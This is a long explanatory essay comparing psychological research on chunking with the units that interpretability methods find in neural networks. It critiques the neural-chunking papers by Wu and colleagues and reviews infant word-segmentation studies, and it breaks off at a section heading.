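# Whether human chunking research predicts the units neural networks represent

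## What a chunk is, and what it would predict about a network

Chunking is the grouping of separate elements into a familiar configuration that memory stores and uses as a single item. *Integrated, Not Isolated*, a paper on multilingualism, gives the example of the letters BBCPHDCIA. Someone who sees only letters has to remember nine items, which is more than most people can hold, but someone who recognizes BBC, PhD and CIA can easily remember them as three. The chunks a reader finds therefore depend on what they have already learned. Since the 1950s psychologists have studied how people form chunks, where one chunk stops and the next begins, how small chunks combine into larger ones, and what experts have in memory that beginners lack.

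People who study artificial neural networks have a problem that looks related. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and to understand what it is computing, researchers have to decide which pieces of that activity to treat as single units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object now called a "feature" (a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's activity, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. If networks group their material the way people do, researchers could use the psychology of chunks to predict which pieces to look for. It is very uncertain whether networks do this, and testing it requires a definition of a chunk precise enough to be proved wrong.

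### From Miller's recoding to many meanings

Miller (1956) popularized the word "chunk" in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, an article about how much people can take in at once. Miller noticed that the number of items people can hold in immediate memory stays much steadier than the amount of information in them, and called the items chunks. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits (a bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice with equally likely answers), and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory were limited in bits, people who can hold seven digits could hold only two or three words, but they manage about five.

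People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller called this recoding, which means grouping the input, naming each group and remembering the names. The experimenter Sidney Smith demonstrated it by practising reading binary digits three at a time and renaming each triple as one digit from 0 to 7, so that 101 became 5. Smith could repeat back 12 of the renamed digits, which encoded 36 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied a recoding scheme for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than the number of digits in each group would predict. Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic, because a person still working on one group loses part of the next.

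Miller admitted that "we are not very definite about what constitutes a chunk". Five remembered words are also about fifteen remembered speech sounds, and we choose the words as the units mostly by intuition. Sixty years later, the term "chunk" had become harder to use because so many fields had adopted it. *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) distinguishes its various meanings. Among computer models of the mind, a chunk is a stored fact such as 2 + 2 = 4 in ACT-R, a rule that pairs a condition with an action in Soar, and a node in a long-term memory network in CHREST. Researchers who study movement use the term for a practised sequence of motions. Writers often cite these meanings together as if they were the same.

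Gobet and colleagues distinguish deliberate from automatic chunking. Smith's recoding was deliberate, a conscious strategy adopted for the task. Automatic chunking happens without intention as a person gains experience, for example when a child learns to speak or a chess player gets used to common positions. Only automatic chunking has a plausible counterpart in networks, because a network in training has no mnemonic tricks to adopt. Automatic chunking is also harder to observe. People can report their deliberate chunks, but psychologists have to infer automatic ones from indirect signs such as pauses and eye movements. The human side of the comparison therefore has measurement error too, which is easy to forget when the network measurements look precise.

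### Chunks and categories

Gobet and colleagues record one use of "chunking" that covers sorting the list "apple, car, plane, orange, boat, banana" into fruit and vehicles. This sorting groups items by similarity, but the letters in BBCPHDCIA form three acronyms without being grouped that way.

*A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) distinguishes concepts from chunks. It defines a concept as a mental structure that stands for a set of entities or situations and describes them by their regularities. A chunk stands for a collection of entities that form a specified configuration or relational pattern. "Category" is a clearer word for what the paper calls a concept. *Dog* and *cat* belong to one category because they appear in similar contexts, and one can usually replace the other in a sentence. *Black* and *cat* form a chunk in "black cat" because they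 occur together in a certain order.

Categories let a learner generalise to cases it has not met, and chunks let it compose larger structures out of smaller ones. TRELLIS, a program by Singaravadivelan and Langley that learns artificial grammars, needs both. It keeps one hierarchy that sorts phrases by their parts and another that sorts words and phrases by their context. A determiner followed by a noun is a chunk, but it is of little use in a new sentence unless the program has also learned which words are nouns.

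Most of what researchers call a "concept" inside a neural network is a category. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is unusually explicit about this. The concepts it looks for are mappings from inputs to fixed classes, and its example, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, sorts boards by whether they have one, two, three or four empty targets left. Older work also tended to look for categories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of studies that tested whether a network's activity contained syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. A network with a clear internal marker for "verb" has learned a category, but this is no evidence about whether it treats "break a leg" as one unit. A good deal of research that seems to bear on chunking is therefore not evidence about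 it.

Chunks and categories call for different tests. To show a category, an experimenter presents new members and looks for the same response, while to show a chunk, the experimenter takes a familiar combination apart and looks for a change. Some researchers distinguish the two less sharply. In *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, Bennett and Gobet (2025) present a computer model that uses chunking mechanisms to learn categories in literature, chess and music, and they argue that chunking plays an essential role in how people form concepts in general. Singaravadivelan and Langley note that a node in a neural network can be viewed either as a graded concept or as a chunk that combines simpler elements. Both points may well be right, but they concern the underlying mechanism, and a single mechanism can produce both chunks and categories.

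### A short vocabulary of networks

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. "The" is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take four or five. The model processes the tokens in successive rounds of computation called *layers*, each using the output of the one before. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each position in the text, often thousands long, called the *activation*. Layers also carry information between positions, which a network needs in order to treat two tokens as one unit. For example, the activation at "York" can depend on whether the word before it was "New".

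A "unit" is any part of this activity that an analyst treats as one thing. It may be a neuron (one number in the list), a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), a cluster of similar activations, or a stretch of activity over several tokens.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact out of activations. The common linear form scores each possible answer by multiplying each number in the activation by a learned weight and adding the results. If a probe can tell from the activation at "York" that "New" came before, the activation contains that information, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues warn readers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information alone.

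To find out what the network uses, researchers interfere with it. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part and seeing how the output changes. *Patching* means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, the activation carried information that affects the answer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning, such interventions test whether a part is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, on a specified range of inputs. The range is important because a part that matters for one set of sentences may not matter for another.

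A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to find candidate units. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and from here on *feature* means one of these entries. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network may represent more things than it has neurons, so that many of them share the same neurons. Training a sparse autoencoder yields only candidates, and researchers still have to show what each feature means and whether the network relies on it.

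*Steering* changes a network's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The usual tool is a steering vector, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a small offset added to the internal representations. For example, adding a direction associated with politeness should make the output more polite. If chunking research identified the units that networks represent, altering those units should be an effective way to steer a network.

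### Six predictions

Six expectations about a trained network follow from the human work, and each of them could fail.

The *frequency* prediction is that parts that often occur together become a unit. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues in which people saw four circles, each with two coloured rings. Every colour appeared equally often, but some pairs of colours shared a circle more often than others, and people remembered the frequent pairs better. By analogy, a network should have units for combinations of parts that often occurred together in its training data. The prediction fails if, among combinations whose parts are equally common, how often the parts occurred together makes no difference to whether the network has a unit for them.

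The *boundary* prediction is that a network's units end where people's chunks end. An experimenter can ask people to divide a text into natural pieces, or time their pauses, and then compare those boundaries with the places where the network's activity changes. A match no better than chance would refute the prediction, and it would remain unsupported if a trivial rule, such as "stop at every full stop", matched people's boundaries just as well as the network did.

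*Unity* means that the network represents the whole as more than its parts. Chang and Awh (2026) report human evidence for unity in a conference poster, *Multi-item arrays are retrieved from long-term memory into working memory*. People memorised arrays of one or three shapes and later recalled them while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Recalling an array produced the pattern that goes with holding a single item in mind, whether the array had one shape or three. A network contradicts the unity prediction if its response to the whole is just the sum of its responses to the parts.

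Psychologists disagree about what happens to a chunk's parts in memory. Norris and colleagues compared two accounts. On the first, memory recodes the parts into a compact stand-in, which frees room for everything else on the list. On the second, called redintegration, short-term memory holds the parts exactly as it would hold unrelated words, and long-term knowledge helps to repair them once they have faded, so only the words in the chunk benefit. In six experiments with 28 people each, the results fit redintegration for two-word chunks and recoding for three-word chunks. A network that builds a two-word phrase from its parts every time would therefore be evidence against the recoding account, which people usually have in mind when they apply chunking to networks, but not against all of chunking research.

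*Nesting* is the prediction that units are built from smaller units. Miller's example was an apprentice telegraph operator, who at first hears each dit and dah separately, then letters, then words, then phrases. The prediction would be false for a network if disabling the unit for a part never disturbed the unit for a whole containing that part. Researchers can also check whether small units appear before large ones in training, but this is weaker evidence because Miller expected the levels to overlap during learning.

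The classic case for *familiarity* is chess. Masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but according to *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, this advantage nearly disappears on random positions. A network's units should likewise respond much less to scrambled material. A unit that responds just as strongly to the same elements in a jumbled order is responding to the elements rather than to their configuration.

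The last prediction, *capacity*, is that units form because capacity is limited. Recoding takes effort, as Smith's volunteers found, and is worthwhile only when memory is limited. In Brady's experiment, the frequent pairs also helped people remember the rare pairs shown beside them, as if the frequent pairs had left more memory for the rest of the display. Similarly, networks with less capacity should form more units than networks with more, or a familiar phrase should leave more capacity for the surrounding text. If networks of very different sizes learn the same units from the same data, limited capacity is not the reason the units exist.

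### The interaction test

The unity prediction needs a number. Choose some response f that can be measured, such as the raw score a network gives to one possible output, known as a *logit*. Measure it with both parts present, with each part alone, and with neither. Then

I = f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

The last term corrects the bookkeeping. Every measurement contains whatever response the network would give anyway, and subtracting the two single-part runs takes that baseline away once too often. With a baseline of 1, a contribution of 3 from A and a contribution of 2 from B, the two possible results look like this:

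- Compositional: 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0. The whole is the sum of its parts.
- Holistic: 9 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 3. The whole adds something that neither part supplies.

*fork around and find out part 2* (Litman, 2026) applies this formula to a chess network. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) apply the same four terms to language models in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. They ablate tokens by replacing them with a meaningless padding token, and they report the size of the result relative to the response to the intact text. This makes texts comparable but discards the sign, so a whole that exceeds its parts can get the same score as one that falls short of them.

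The answer also depends on the scale. Take a yes-or-no output whose logit is −4 with neither part, −2 with either part alone and 0 with both. In logits the interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which is perfectly compositional. The same four responses as probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of 0.28. Litman works in logits, while Singhvi and colleagues first convert theirs to probabilities, so their results aren't directly comparable.

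Even on a fixed scale, a positive interaction shows only that the parts' contributions do not simply add up. The network need not have stored the combination as an item, because two parts can affect each other's contributions in many other ways. An interaction near zero is more informative, at least for the response and layer measured.

### What the training text already explains

A network could satisfy several of the six predictions without resembling human memory in any interesting way. The rival explanation is that it has learned corpus statistics, meaning which tokens occur in the training text, how often, and next to what. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and good prediction amounts to compression because a good predictor can be used to store the text in fewer bits. Any learner that compresses data will pick up frequent patterns, even if it has no short-term memory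 or psychology.

The most common kind of software for cutting text into tokens starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, merges them into one symbol, and repeats. This produces frequent units built out of smaller frequent units, so a procedure that does little more than count satisfies both the frequency and nesting predictions.

The familiarity prediction is nearly as easy to satisfy, since scrambled text is rare and any statistical learner does worse on rare text. The boundary prediction is a stronger test, but weaker than it seems. The next letter is harder to guess at the start of a word than in the middle, so a learner that tracks predictability will find many of the boundaries people find. The informative cases are those where people's boundaries differ from the statistical ones.

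Corpus statistics can also explain, without using chunks, a result that chunking predicts wrongly. The pieces of a single word are among the most familiar combinations in language, so on a simple reading of the unity prediction they should interact strongly. Singhvi and colleagues found that in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, pieces of the same word interacted less than average, although the words of an idiom interacted more. Their investigation suggests that the pieces of a word are predictable from context, whereas idioms often consist of common words that change each other's meaning.

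Human data cannot always separate a chunk from a statistical gradient either. In Brady's colour experiment, recall followed the length of a Huffman code, a standard compression scheme that gives shorter codes to more common symbols. A model with discrete chunks also fitted well, and Brady and colleagues suggested that chunking may be a discrete approximation to some smoother form of compression. A loose resemblance between a network and a person therefore cannot show that the network represents chunks rather than a statistical gradient.

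So chunking research is informative here only where it predicts more than corpus statistics do. "Of the" is one of the most common word pairs in English, so raw counts favour it over "hot dog", though hardly anyone would call "of the" a single unit and "hot dog" clearly is one. But a slightly better statistic, which allows for how common each word is by itself, favours "hot dog", so beating raw counts proves very little. A convincing test would match strings on the best statistics available, choosing pairs where people treat one string as a chunk and the other as a loose sequence, and find that the network also treats them differently. The capacity prediction allows another kind of test, because an experimenter can keep the text fixed and change only the available capacity. Without such a control, a match between a network's units and human chunks may mean only that the network and people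 learned from the same language.

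## A direct attempt: finding chunks in network activity

If networks group their material into chunks, a procedure that finds chunks in text might also find them in activations. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (February 2025). They extended the work to more networks and added more tests in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

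Both papers start from what they call the reflection hypothesis, the idea that the activity of a well-trained network should mirror the regularities in its training data. A sequence that recurs in the data, such as ABCD, should produce a recurring pattern of activity in the network. An analyst could then divide the activity into these patterns, much as a listener divides speech into words.

The hypothesis is about data and makes no claim about people. It would be true even of a network that had learned only corpus statistics, which is the rival explanation that any claim about human-like chunks has to do better than. Wu and colleagues then draw on psychology, arguing that people cope with large amounts of sensory input by picking out whatever recurs, and that analysts could cope with large amounts of network activity in the same way. This could be good advice for analysts even if networks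 are nothing like people.

These papers also use "chunk" differently from psychology. The grouped elements are neurons rather than letters, words or chess pieces, and a chunk is a pattern of activity that recurs across some set of neurons. Such a pattern may represent a chunk in the psychological sense ("cheesecake"), but it may equally represent a category (adjectives) or a single token ("the"), so "neural chunk" is a safer name for it.

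### The model of human learning behind the hypothesis

The approach grew out of the hierarchical chunking model (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Structure from the Ground up*), a program that imitates how people learn sequences. The program starts with single symbols and reads through a sequence, at each step taking the longest chunk it knows that fits. It counts how often each chunk occurs and how often one chunk follows another. It then uses a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two events are independent, to find neighbouring chunks that depend on each other. In the idealised version, the program joins the most frequent of these pairs into a new chunk, rereads the sequence with the larger vocabulary, and repeats this until the remaining chunks look independent.

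The string ABCDEABCDEEABCD is short enough to work by hand. It has 14 pairs of neighbours: AB, BC and CD occur three times each, DE and EA twice, and EE once. Three pairs tie for first place, so start with the leftmost:

- Join A and B: AB C D E AB C D E E AB C D
- Join AB and C: ABC D E ABC D E E ABC D
- Join ABC and D: ABCD E ABCD E E ABCD

Fifteen symbols have become six, and five pairs of neighbours remain. The most frequent are ABCD followed by E and E followed by ABCD, with two occurrences each. For both, the chi-squared statistic is about 2.2, and the program needs more than 3.84 to reject independence at the 5% level. It therefore stops, with ABCD as its largest chunk. (Five pairs are far too few for a trustworthy chi-squared test, but the arithmetic is the same for a long sequence.)

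Byte-pair encoding, the usual procedure for cutting text into tokens, would make the same three joins. It would then join ABCD with E, unless it had already reached its target vocabulary size, because it uses only how often a pair occurs. The test of dependence is the main difference between byte-pair encoding and this model of human chunking. The test is an improvement, but it is still a statistic computed from the text, so psychology would deserve very little credit if a network's units matched the model's chunks.

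Wu and colleagues proved that the idealised model recovers the true hierarchy of chunks as the sequence grows without limit. The proof assumes that the sequence was made by drawing chunks independently from such a hierarchy, which is not how people write English.

They also compared the model with people, using reaction times from 47 participants who had seen a long sequence built from two chunks, ABC and D. With practice, people anticipated several upcoming elements at once. The hierarchical chunking model also began forming longer chunks early. The comparison model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary of it, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. It showed no chunking until after step 300, and its chunks then grew more slowly. Both models' predictions were related to people's reaction times, but the chunking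 model's were related more strongly (a regression coefficient of 16.74, against 9.24 for the recurrent network).

This result complicates the later project, because part of the evidence for the hierarchical chunking model as a model of people is that it fit human data better than a neural network did. That comparison was about learning, so a fully trained network might still end up with similar units, but the comparison is a reason to expect differences.

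In the same paper, Wu and colleagues applied the model to brain activity as well as sequences. They ran it on brain scans of 155 people aged 3 to 40 who were watching a silent film, and it grouped brain regions that tended to become active together. These groups were larger on average in older participants, but the correlation was weak (0.23). They also suggested trying the method on the hidden units of artificial networks, which the 2025 papers did.

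### Small networks with planted patterns

The first of the three extraction methods, *discrete sequence chunking*, is the merge procedure applied to hidden states. It has to turn lists of numbers into symbols first. For each neuron separately, it sorts the values the neuron takes into a few clusters and numbers them. Suppose there are three neurons, and at one moment they fall into clusters 2, 0 and 1. The symbol for that moment is 201. In general, for an activation h with d neurons,

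symbol = C(h₁) C(h₂) … C(h_d)

where C returns the number of the cluster nearest to a neuron's value. A stretch of activity becomes a string of these symbols, and the method repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pairs above some threshold. It drops the chi-squared test, so it is closer to byte-pair encoding than to the model of human learning. Wu and colleagues themselves cite text compression and tokenization as earlier uses of the idea.

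The researchers tested the method on small recurrent networks trained to predict the next letter of artificial sequences. The simplest sequence repeated ABCD continuously. In the next, ABCD appeared occasionally in a long run of Es, and in the hardest, it appeared among random Es, Fs and Gs. The hidden states showed visible recurring patterns wherever ABCD occurred. A lookup table from symbols to letters then identified the inputs in the test sequence without error.

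That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the current letter and the previous state, so the current letter is usually easy to read back. Recurring patterns are also close to guaranteed, because a network that gradually forgets earlier letters will pass through much the same states whenever the same sequence arrives. An untrained network would often do this too.

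A comparison with an untrained network is therefore more informative, and the February paper makes one. The sequence contained three words, CDAB, AB and ABCD, scattered among Es, so the letters AB could belong to any of the three. The trained network had more distinct states than the untrained one, and Wu and colleagues conclude that training creates new states to separate the same letters in different contexts.

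Their explanation is only partly right. They say that the network should predict E after an AB that stands alone and CD after the AB in ABCD. If the words are drawn independently, no network reading from left to right can do this, because the two cases have the same past when B arrives. The network can distinguish both of them from the AB that ends CDAB, since C and D came first, and it can separate the two kinds of CD in the same way. The extra states are probably evidence that the network keeps track of what it has just read, which it has to do to predict well, but they don't settle whether it treats ABCD as one item.

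The last of these experiments varied the depth of nesting. The vocabulary began with the letters A to D, and each round added a new word made by joining two existing words at random. The filler letter E made up 80% of the draws. As the vocabulary grew deeper, the method found more and longer neural chunks.

This fits the reflection hypothesis. It doesn't yet show that units are built from smaller units, since running the same merge procedure directly on the letters would also produce more and longer chunks as the vocabulary deepened. To test the nesting prediction, an experimenter would have to disable the state for AB and see whether the network gets worse at processing ABCD. The method also can't test the frequency prediction, because it joins only frequent pairs and so never returns a rare one.

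### Finding a named word in a large model

Clustering every neuron separately becomes impractical in a model like LLaMA-3-8B, Meta's open-weight language model, which has 4,096 numbers in each activation. For such models Wu and colleagues use *population averaging*. The analyst first chooses a pattern, for example the word "cheese", and collects the activations at every position where it occurs in a training text. Write V for those positions, n for how many there are, and hᵢⱼ for the value of neuron i at position j. The method takes each neuron's average:

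mᵢ = (1/n) × the sum of hᵢⱼ over all j in V

It then keeps only the neurons that stay close to their average every time the word occurs. With a tolerance t, the set of kept neurons is

C = all neurons i for which |hᵢⱼ − mᵢ| ≤ t at every j in V

Next it measures how far the kept neurons ever stray from their averages taken together:

Δ = the largest value, over all j in V, of (1/d) × the sum of (hᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² over i in C

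A new activation x counts as an instance of "cheese" if

(1/d) × the sum of (xᵢ − mᵢ)² over i in C ≤ Δ

Geometrically, the neural chunk is a ball around the average activation, and an activation belongs to the chunk if it falls inside the ball. Wu and colleagues call the tolerance, Δ, the radius, but Δ is a squared distance divided by the number of neurons, d, so the actual radius is √(dΔ). They try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and choose the one that best separates the word from everything else in the training text.

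Suppose a network had three neurons and "cheese" occurred three times. Neuron 1 takes the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, neuron 2 is always 0.1, and neuron 3 takes the values 0.5, −0.7 and 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method keeps neurons 1 and 2 and drops neuron 3. The largest deviation is 0.1² divided by 3, or about 0.003. If neuron 1 is 0 for another word, that word's distance is at least 0.33, far outside the ball.

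Neuron 2 shows a weakness in the selection rule. If its value is 0.1 for every word, it has nothing to do with cheese, yet it passes the tolerance for "cheese", as it would for any other word. Such neurons do little harm to detection because they add almost nothing to any distance, but including them means C can't be read as the set of neurons that represent the word. A better rule would select neurons that vary less on "cheese" than on text in general.

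Wu and colleagues also applied the method to positions just before and just after a word, to see how the network anticipates and remembers it. They report that fewer neurons are responsible for predicting a coming word than for encoding the current or a past one. But the number of neurons in C depends on how many are nearly constant anyway and on the tolerance chosen in each case, so a stricter tolerance alone could produce a smaller set.

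The method sets its threshold, Δ, to the largest deviation seen in training, so every training occurrence of the word falls inside the ball. The detection rate on the training text is therefore 100% whatever the tolerance. Only false alarms can guide the choice of tolerance, and detection has to be tested on new text.

For "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", the February paper reports that the method had high detection rates and few false alarms at every layer of LLaMA-3-8B. Wu and colleagues extended the method to the 100 most common English words and, for the conference, to other architectures. Their slides list T5, which encodes a whole input before producing any output; RWKV, a large recurrent network; and Mamba, which belongs to a newer family called state space models.

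These tests were likely to succeed. Before LLaMA's first layer, the activation at a position depends only on the token there, so every occurrence of a given token starts out identical. The early layers change this activation gradually, so a detector placed there mostly identifies the token itself. Wu and colleagues found that detection was more reliable in early layers than in late ones, and suggest that later layers do more to separate contexts. Both explanations may be true. The 100 most common words, such as "the", "of" and "and", are nearly all single tokens, so detecting them doesn't show how a network groups several tokens.

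"Cheesecake" is the more promising case because it has recognisable parts. For a word of several tokens, the method uses the activation on the last one. Telling "cheesecake" from "cake" would show that this activation also carries information about "cheese" only if both words ended in the same token. They probably don't, because tokenizers of this kind usually have different tokens for a word after a space and for the same letters inside a longer word. A detector could therefore separate the two words by their final tokens, without any grouping by the network.

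Even a clear success would leave the unity prediction untested, because the method only tests whether a pattern of activity reliably accompanies a word. It doesn't compare the response to "cheesecake" with the responses to "cheese" and "cake", so a network that simply added up the two parts could pass. It would probably also find a neural chunk for "of the", which people hardly treat as a unit, because the activation at "the" usually carries some trace of the word before. Population averaging is a kind of probe, as described in the first section, so success shows that information is present. Wu and colleagues go further by overwriting or zeroing the kept neurons, which shifts what LLaMA writes about. This is evidence that the neurons can steer the output, but only weak evidence about whether the unit is a chunk.

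The method also needs labels in advance, so it can confirm that a network responds consistently to a known pattern but can't discover new ones. This is less of a drawback for testing psychology than for exploring a network. To support the psychological prediction, the method would have to find tighter or more distinctive activity for chunks than for loose sequences, using matched strings of the kind described in the first section. That comparison would be far more informative than high detection rates for 100 common words.

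### Stories with the same plot

The NeurIPS work includes a test that comes closer to chunking than its tests of single words. Wu and colleagues describe a *schema*, a familiar order of events in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it, and reacts. One training story involves a bakery, a chocolate muffin and a nearby park, while a test story involves a coffee shop and a latte. The control stories also mention eating but don't follow the schema. In one, someone microwaves leftovers and eats on the couch while scrolling through a phone.

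The paper reports that neural chunks encode the schema as well as concrete words. If so, the network responds to four events in order, with different words filling each place. This would be a chunk in the full psychological sense, and much more interesting than the chunk for "cheese".

The choice of controls is the weak point, because in the paper's examples the two kinds of story differ in vocabulary as well as plot. The schema stories include buying, ordering and shops, while the controls include leftovers and food from home. A detector that had learned only to recognize buying food would separate many of them.

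The chess experiments in the first section suggest a better control, which is to keep the elements of a story and scramble their order. A story in which someone smiles, takes a bite, walks to the park, buys a muffin and then arrives at the bakery has almost the same vocabulary as the original but not its familiar order. If the neural chunk survived the scrambling, the network would be responding to the topic, which is a category. If it disappeared, the network would be responding to the configuration, although this test would not rule out corpus statistics as the explanation, since scrambled stories are also less likely as text.

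### The comparison with sparse autoencoder features

Wu and colleagues say in their slides that neural chunks decode words such as "cheese" and "cake" better than the best features from a sparse autoencoder do. Since sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for finding candidate units, this comparison seems to favor the approach inspired by psychology.

The comparison favors the chunk. A neural chunk can draw on thousands of neurons, and labelled examples of the word determine which neurons to include, their expected values and the allowed deviation. A feature is a single direction that the autoencoder learned without labels. Labels serve only to select the best feature for "cheese" from those already learned. The autoencoder may also have spread the word over several features, for example one for dairy foods and another for the token itself. No single feature would then match the whole population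 of neurons, even if a few features together carried the same information.

The comparison does suggest that someone with labelled examples of a word may detect it better with population averaging than with a single autoencoder feature. But the natural baseline for that task is an ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples. A fairer comparison of methods for *finding* units would test the autoencoder against another method that works without labels.

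### Discovery without labels

Wu and colleagues have such a method, *unsupervised chunk discovery*, and it is the nearest of the three to what a researcher would want from a theory of chunks. It learns a dictionary D of K typical activations, each a list of d numbers. For every activation in the data, it finds the dictionary entry pointing in the most similar direction, and it adjusts the entries to make these best matches as close as possible. With M activations x₁ to x_M, it minimises

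L = −(1/M) × the sum over m of the largest cos(D_k, x_m) among all entries k

where the cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For LLaMA-3-8B, K was 2,000 and d was 4,096, with a separate dictionary for each layer. The activations came from the model reading Jane Austen's *Emma* sentence by sentence.

This formula is the existing objective of spherical k-means, a familiar clustering method for data where direction matters and length does not, and it did not come from psychology. If each activation is rescaled to a vector u of length 1, and each dictionary entry to a vector c of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(c, u). The entry with the largest cosine is therefore also the nearest one, so minimising L means placing 2,000 centres so that each activation is close to its nearest centre.

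The method assigns each activation to exactly one cluster, even when the token is at once a noun, the subject of its sentence and the end of a familiar phrase. A sparse autoencoder can use several features at the same position. A more serious problem for chunking is that each data point is the activation at a single position. The loss does not depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling all the activations from *Emma* would not change the best dictionary.

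The method therefore can't find a unit that spans several tokens, though it could find a trace of one. If "York" after "New" had a very different activation from "York" after "Duke of", the two might land in separate clusters. An analyst would still have to work out from examples what distinguished the clusters, because the method doesn't record which tokens belong together. In the February paper, Wu and colleagues list multi-token chunks in unsupervised discovery among the improvements they leave to future work.

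The clusters it did find look like categories. The paper labelled the first 5,000 words of the text by part of speech and looked for the cluster that best matched each label at each layer. Some matches were strong, most clearly for possessives, and the best ones were in earlier layers. Commas had similar activations to one another in the early layers, as did adjectives, but both groups split up in later layers. These results help describe the network, but they are not evidence about chunks.

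Some of the strong matches may have an even simpler explanation. The standard part-of-speech labels used in the study include a separate one for the possessive ending, which is nearly always the same two characters, *'s*. If the result for possessives is based on this label, a cluster that only detected that token would match it almost perfectly, with no grammar involved.

One fairly obvious way to fill the gap is to combine the two methods. Unsupervised discovery turns a text into a sequence of cluster numbers, one per token, and the merge procedure from discrete sequence chunking could then join numbers that often occur side by side. This would produce a list of multi-token units from a large model's activity without any labels. Researchers would also have to run the same procedure on the tokens themselves, because if both lists put their boundaries in the same places, the network's activity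 has added nothing to what researchers could learn from the text alone.

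## Where one unit ends, and how units nest

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to work out where words end before knowing any. Psychologists have spent thirty years studying how infants do this, and their answer is precise enough to compare with a network.

### How infants find words

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played babies two minutes of synthetic speech. The stream consisted of four invented three-syllable words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order and without pauses or stress. The only clue to where a word ended was the *transitional probability*, the chance that one particular syllable follows another:

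P(Y after X) = number of times XY occurs / number of times X occurs

The stream had 180 words, made by repeating four different words, so each occurred about 45 times. "Da" followed "bi" every time, so the probability of "da" after "bi" was 45/45 = 1. After "ku" the next word could be any of the other three, so "pa" followed only about 15 times, a probability of 15/45 = 1/3. A learner that puts a boundary wherever this probability drops will recover all four words.

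In one experiment, 24 babies heard a stream of this kind, followed by words and *part-words*, which join the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. They listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds, versus 6.77 for the words), presumably because the part-words seemed newer.

A simpler explanation was that the babies could have gone by how often they had heard each sequence, since a part-word like *kupado* occurs about 15 times in such a stream and *bidaku* about 45 times. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, therefore matched words and part-words for frequency. For example, two of the words might occur 90 times each and the other two 45 times each. If one common word follows the other half the time, the part-word across their boundary occurs 45 times, as often as a rare word, but the probability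 of going from the first word to the second is only 1/2. Babies could still tell words from part-words.

Eight-month-olds can use a better statistic than raw counts, although Aslin and Saffran (2025) note in *Statistical learning* that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. For a network, the finding predicts boundaries where the next item is hard to guess, but corpus statistics alone would produce the same boundaries.

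### Tracking boundaries or storing chunks

A learner could pass these tests by tracking the probabilities, without storing any words, or by storing chunks and letting the boundaries fall between them. PARSER, a program that Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter published in 1998, stores chunks and never calculates a probability. It cuts the incoming syllables into small groups at random and gives each group a weight, which grows when the group recurs and decays otherwise. Once a group has enough weight, the program uses it as a unit when processing later speech. *Bidaku* survives because it recurs often, while *kupado* fades.

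TRACX, which Robert French, Caspar Addyman and Denis Mareschal introduced in 2011, does something similar with a small neural network. The network compresses two neighbouring items into an internal code, then reconstructs them from it. If the reconstruction is accurate enough, the code replaces the pair and combines with the next syllable as a single item.

The two kinds of learner should differ on fragments of words. The pair *bida*, from inside *bidaku*, has a transitional probability of 1, and so does a complete two-syllable word. A learner that only tracks probabilities should find them equally familiar, whereas one that stores chunks should favour the complete word. In 2009, Giroux and Rey found that adults recognised whole words better than fragments after ten minutes of listening but not after two, as PARSER predicts.

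Other results favour the view that people track transitional probabilities. Endress and Mehler, also in 2009, tested adults on "phantom words", which never occurred in the stream but had the same transitional probabilities as the words that did. People found them as familiar as words they had heard 600 times, which is hard to explain if they had stored the words whole. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* reports that newborns follow the probabilities but remember only the first syllable of each word. In *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words*, 17-month-olds learned meanings for both the words and frequent sequences that crossed a word boundary.

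My best summary of this would be that people do both, and that storage probably takes more exposure than tracking.

Both kinds of learner put boundaries in the same places, so matching boundaries can't show that a network has stored anything. The fragment test could show storage if the network treated whole words differently from fragments with the same transitional probabilities.

### Brain rhythms for phrases and sentences

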